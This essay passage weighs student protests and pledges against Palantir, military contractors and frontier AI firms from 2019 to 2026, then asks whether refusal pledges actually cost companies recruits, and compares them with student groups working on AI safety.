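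Students at 16 American and British universities protested on the same day that November. *Campus activists find a target at the intersection of immigration and technology* (Kesslen and Ingram, 2019) describes a student at Duke who stood beside Palantir's table and asked people in the queue whether they knew about its work for ICE. She said some of them left. Three conferences, including the Grace Hopper Celebration, the largest gathering of women in computing, had also stopped taking Palantir's sponsorship that year.

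The universities mostly declined to act. Carnegie Mellon rejected a demand to end its relationship with Palantir, saying it supported both the protesters and the students who wanted to consider working at the company. Palantir said its work for ICE helped fight human trafficking and find terrorists.

In Campus Reform's *Students at Harvard, Berkeley, etc*, a Berkeley spokesman said that 200 of the university's 42,000 students had signed, about one in 200. That usefully corrects headlines about "Berkeley students", but Palantir would never have hired most of the 42,000. The spokesman didn't say how many of the computing students Palantir hoped to recruit had signed, which would be more informative. Stanford students had protested against a Salesforce speaker that spring, according to #NoTechForICE, although Campus Reform, a conservative outlet, claimed that nobody protested against Amazon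 or Salesforce, which had similar contracts.

The pledge grew to 3,782 signatures by July 2024, but the counter on Mijente's *Students Pledge #NoTechForICE* had reached only 3,788 in May 2026. Meanwhile, ICE kept buying from Palantir. 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions* also reports that in 2025 Palantir was advertising at American colleges, telling students that too few people in Silicon Valley had asked "what ought to be built". The pledge did not end the contracts, and public evidence that it made hiring harder for Palantir is difficult to find.

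The dispute has spread to Switzerland, where Palantir was due to attend the October 2026 careers fair at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne. CLADS's *Condemnation of Palantir’s participation at the EPFL Forum* (2026), a statement by student and staff groups, accused the organisers of inviting a company involved in mass surveillance. The organisers replied that Palantir had signed up on its own initiative and that letting it attend was not an endorsement. According to Blick's *Big Tech und Überwachung*, the students' association said that more than 900 survey responses showed that students were unhappy. That is far more people than usually attend a protest, but students who disliked Palantir were probably the most likely to respond.

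### Career fairs and the freedom to refuse

American students protested at several career fairs in 2026. At San José State University on 17 February, about a dozen students demonstrated outside and five students and alumni chanted by the entrance. Administrators shut the queue for an hour. Later that week, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin moved an information session online. *Students disrupt war profiteers’ participation in San Jose State University career fair*, a report in Fight Back! News, called the move a partial victory. The outlet supports the protesters, so its account may leave out the views of students in the queue.

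At Colorado State University, five student groups objected to three companies they accused of helping Israel's war in Gaza. An organiser said their petition had about 200 signatures. One of the companies, Woodward, did not attend a fair on 26 February, but The Collegian, the student newspaper, did not report why.

Khan reports that a Berkeley group called STEM for Palestine holds alternative career fairs and talks by former technology workers. The fairs help because hearing what is wrong with Google doesn't help a student find a job elsewhere. The group formed around Peyrin Kao, a computing lecturer who went on hunger strike for 38 days in 2025 over the use of technology in Gaza. The university later suspended him without pay for a term, saying that he had misused his classroom for political advocacy.

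In *A Critical Discussion of Student Ethical Responsibility and University Militarism*, Wilson and Bowen (2026) argue that engineering schools present military contractors to working-class students as a respectable way out of financial insecurity, and say little about what the weapons do. Wilson is an undergraduate at California State University, Los Angeles, where Bowen teaches and contractors sponsor final-year projects. They cite research suggesting that students from racial minorities are more likely to want work that helps society. Because these students tend to have less money, they are less able to turn down an employer whose work conflicts with that aim.

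Wilson and Bowen therefore put most of the blame on universities, though they don't regard students as "purely victims". They want universities to cut their ties with military contractors, to let staff and students help decide how, and to teach engineers about the effects of weapons. Their argument about money is persuasive, because blame depends partly on freedom to act otherwise, and a graduate who supports her parents has less of that freedom than one whose parents will pay her rent. Her financial need makes her less to blame for taking the job, but it doesn't make the job harmless.

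Their wider conclusion assumes that the American arms industry largely harms the public. They state this assumption openly but don't test it, and plenty of engineering students would reject it. Earlier research that they cite found students who recognised ethical problems in the aerospace industry but thought them necessary or justifiable. Someone who wants to build air defences for a city under bombardment has also thought about other people's lives. A university could tell students much more about what contractors make and still let them decide whether to apply. That information would also help students who take the job.

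### The walkouts of 20 October

The largest planned student protest of 2026 was about AI. The group Irreplaceable organised walkouts for 20 October with partners including a nurses' union and climate campaigners. They demanded a freeze on AI development until the public had a say in it, a share in its economic benefits, and protection from catastrophic risks. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon on the risks, but its main message is that "the people" should decide AI's future instead of chief executives.

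Organisers expected students from more than 50 campuses to join the walkout, according to Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*. A national count of those who took part is hard to find. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) gives one of the few turnout figures, "dozens" at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. If 50 sites had drawn 50 people each, the total would have been 2,500, probably fewer than took part at MIT alone in 1969, though Purchase may not have been typical.

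Students walked out for different reasons. WTXL, a local television station, reported that those at Florida A&M University worried about AI surveillance and software rejecting their job applications. The organiser at the Colorado School of Mines, an environmental engineering student, talked about the climate, classmates who used AI to cheat, and computing students graduating when employers no longer wanted them (Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*). In Boston, the president of a teachers' union wanted "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News (2026).

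A broad coalition can put more pressure on a government than a few engineers, and people who bear a risk have a right to object whether or not they can write code. But most of these complaints concern public control or the students' own prospects. Irreplaceable's three demands did not include a promise by computing students to refuse jobs at frontier AI companies, so a student at Mines could have marched for a freeze in October and applied to OpenAI in November without breaking any commitment. Her choices might even have been consistent, if she thought only a law could stop the race.

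### Refusing to use AI

Many students object to AI on their own campuses. In May 2026 protesters demanded that American universities stop using it for grading, lesson planning and graduation ceremonies, according to ThePrint's *Northeastern, Columbia and more* (2026). Graduates at several ceremonies booed speakers who mentioned AI, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Hollingsworth and Gecker (2026), in *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*, link the booing to fears about careers.

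Nearly 200 students walked out of an arts school in New Haven, Connecticut, in November after it used AI to make a poster celebrating one of them. This was the highest reported turnout among the recent protests. The student on the poster did not want companies to train AI on his picture, and another organiser, a poet, feared they would train it on her poems (WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026)). The principal supported the students' right to an opinion but marked them absent.

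A student who won't use a chatbot is making a choice about her own conduct as a customer, and if enough people join her, companies will earn less from building chatbots. The New Haven students also objected to what someone else might do with their work without their consent. An engineer who collects training data has to answer that objection even if she never meets the people whose work she collects.

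### Students who work on safety

Other students who fear AI respond by learning how to make it safer. MIT AI Alignment and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team run reading courses on the risks of advanced AI and support students who want to research them. Similar groups meet at Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge and Oxford. Their members usually need the same technical skills as the people who build frontier models.

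This is a reasonable way to take on forward-looking responsibility. Someone has to find out why a model deceives its users, and students who only refuse to build models won't do that work. But a group like this can also become a recruiting channel for frontier companies, and if Yoshua Bengio is right, even safety staff at those companies contribute to the AI race. A student who worries about this could work for an outside evaluator or a university instead.

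The two approaches can support each other. Protesters can make politicians willing to regulate AI, while people with technical training can explain what a rule should require. They can also hinder each other if protesters treat anyone who studies machine learning as an accomplice, or if the researchers dismiss the protesters as ignorant.

### Are pledges cheap?

The direct effect of a pledge not to work for a company depends at least as much on who signs it as on how many do. Students who would not have been offered a job there give up nothing by refusing one, and the company loses no recruits. As an invented example, suppose 1,200 students sign, one in ten of them would otherwise have applied, and one in 20 of those applicants would have received an offer. The company loses six possible recruits. If 1,200 strong computing students had signed instead, and half of them would have applied and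 one in five of those applicants would have received an offer, the company would lose 120.

Mijente's signature totals don't show how much the protest at each campus would worry Palantir. Its petition for MIT had 363 signatures and its petition for the University of Puget Sound, a small liberal arts college, had 362, but Palantir would surely worry more about the students at MIT.

The objection is weaker against the Maven pledge. Of the first 26 people listed on the petition, 14 gave computer science as their field. A recruiter was already writing to Salehi, who told Gizmodo that several signatories had interviewed or interned at Google. Other students supported the pledge but were afraid to sign because of their immigration status or confidentiality agreements with technology companies.

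Nobody enforces these pledges, however. A student can sign at 19 and accept a job offer from the company at 22, when she has debts and the protest is over. The names on the Google pledge are public, so a researcher could find out where the signatories went to work. Until someone does, the pledges are much stronger evidence of what students thought when they signed than of what they did later.

Defenders of pledges can reply that pledges change what a profession regards as normal. A student whom Palantir would never hire may share a flat with one it would, and if friends start asking about the company's customers, the second student will need a reason to take the job. This seems plausible, and the conferences that dropped Palantir are some evidence for it. Kesslen and Ingram quote a recruiter who thought protests could prompt engineers already thinking of leaving to quit.

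But another recruiter said that fewer than 10% of candidates asked about an employer's position on social issues, so any new norm had not spread far by 2019. The campaigners' favourite precedent is the 1960s student protests against Dow Chemical, which made napalm for the Vietnam War. The protests were so fierce that Dow's recruiters reportedly packed a lunch in case students locked them in a classroom. This precedent is also less encouraging than it looks, because Dow stopped making napalm in 1969, when another company won the contract.

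A profession can also adopt a bad norm. If computing graduates came to regard all military work as shameful, a country under attack might struggle to find people to write its air-defence software. A job applicant's friends will do more good by asking what a company's product does, and to whom, than by asking only which side of history she wants to be on. She can put the same questions about the product to the recruiter without signing anything first.
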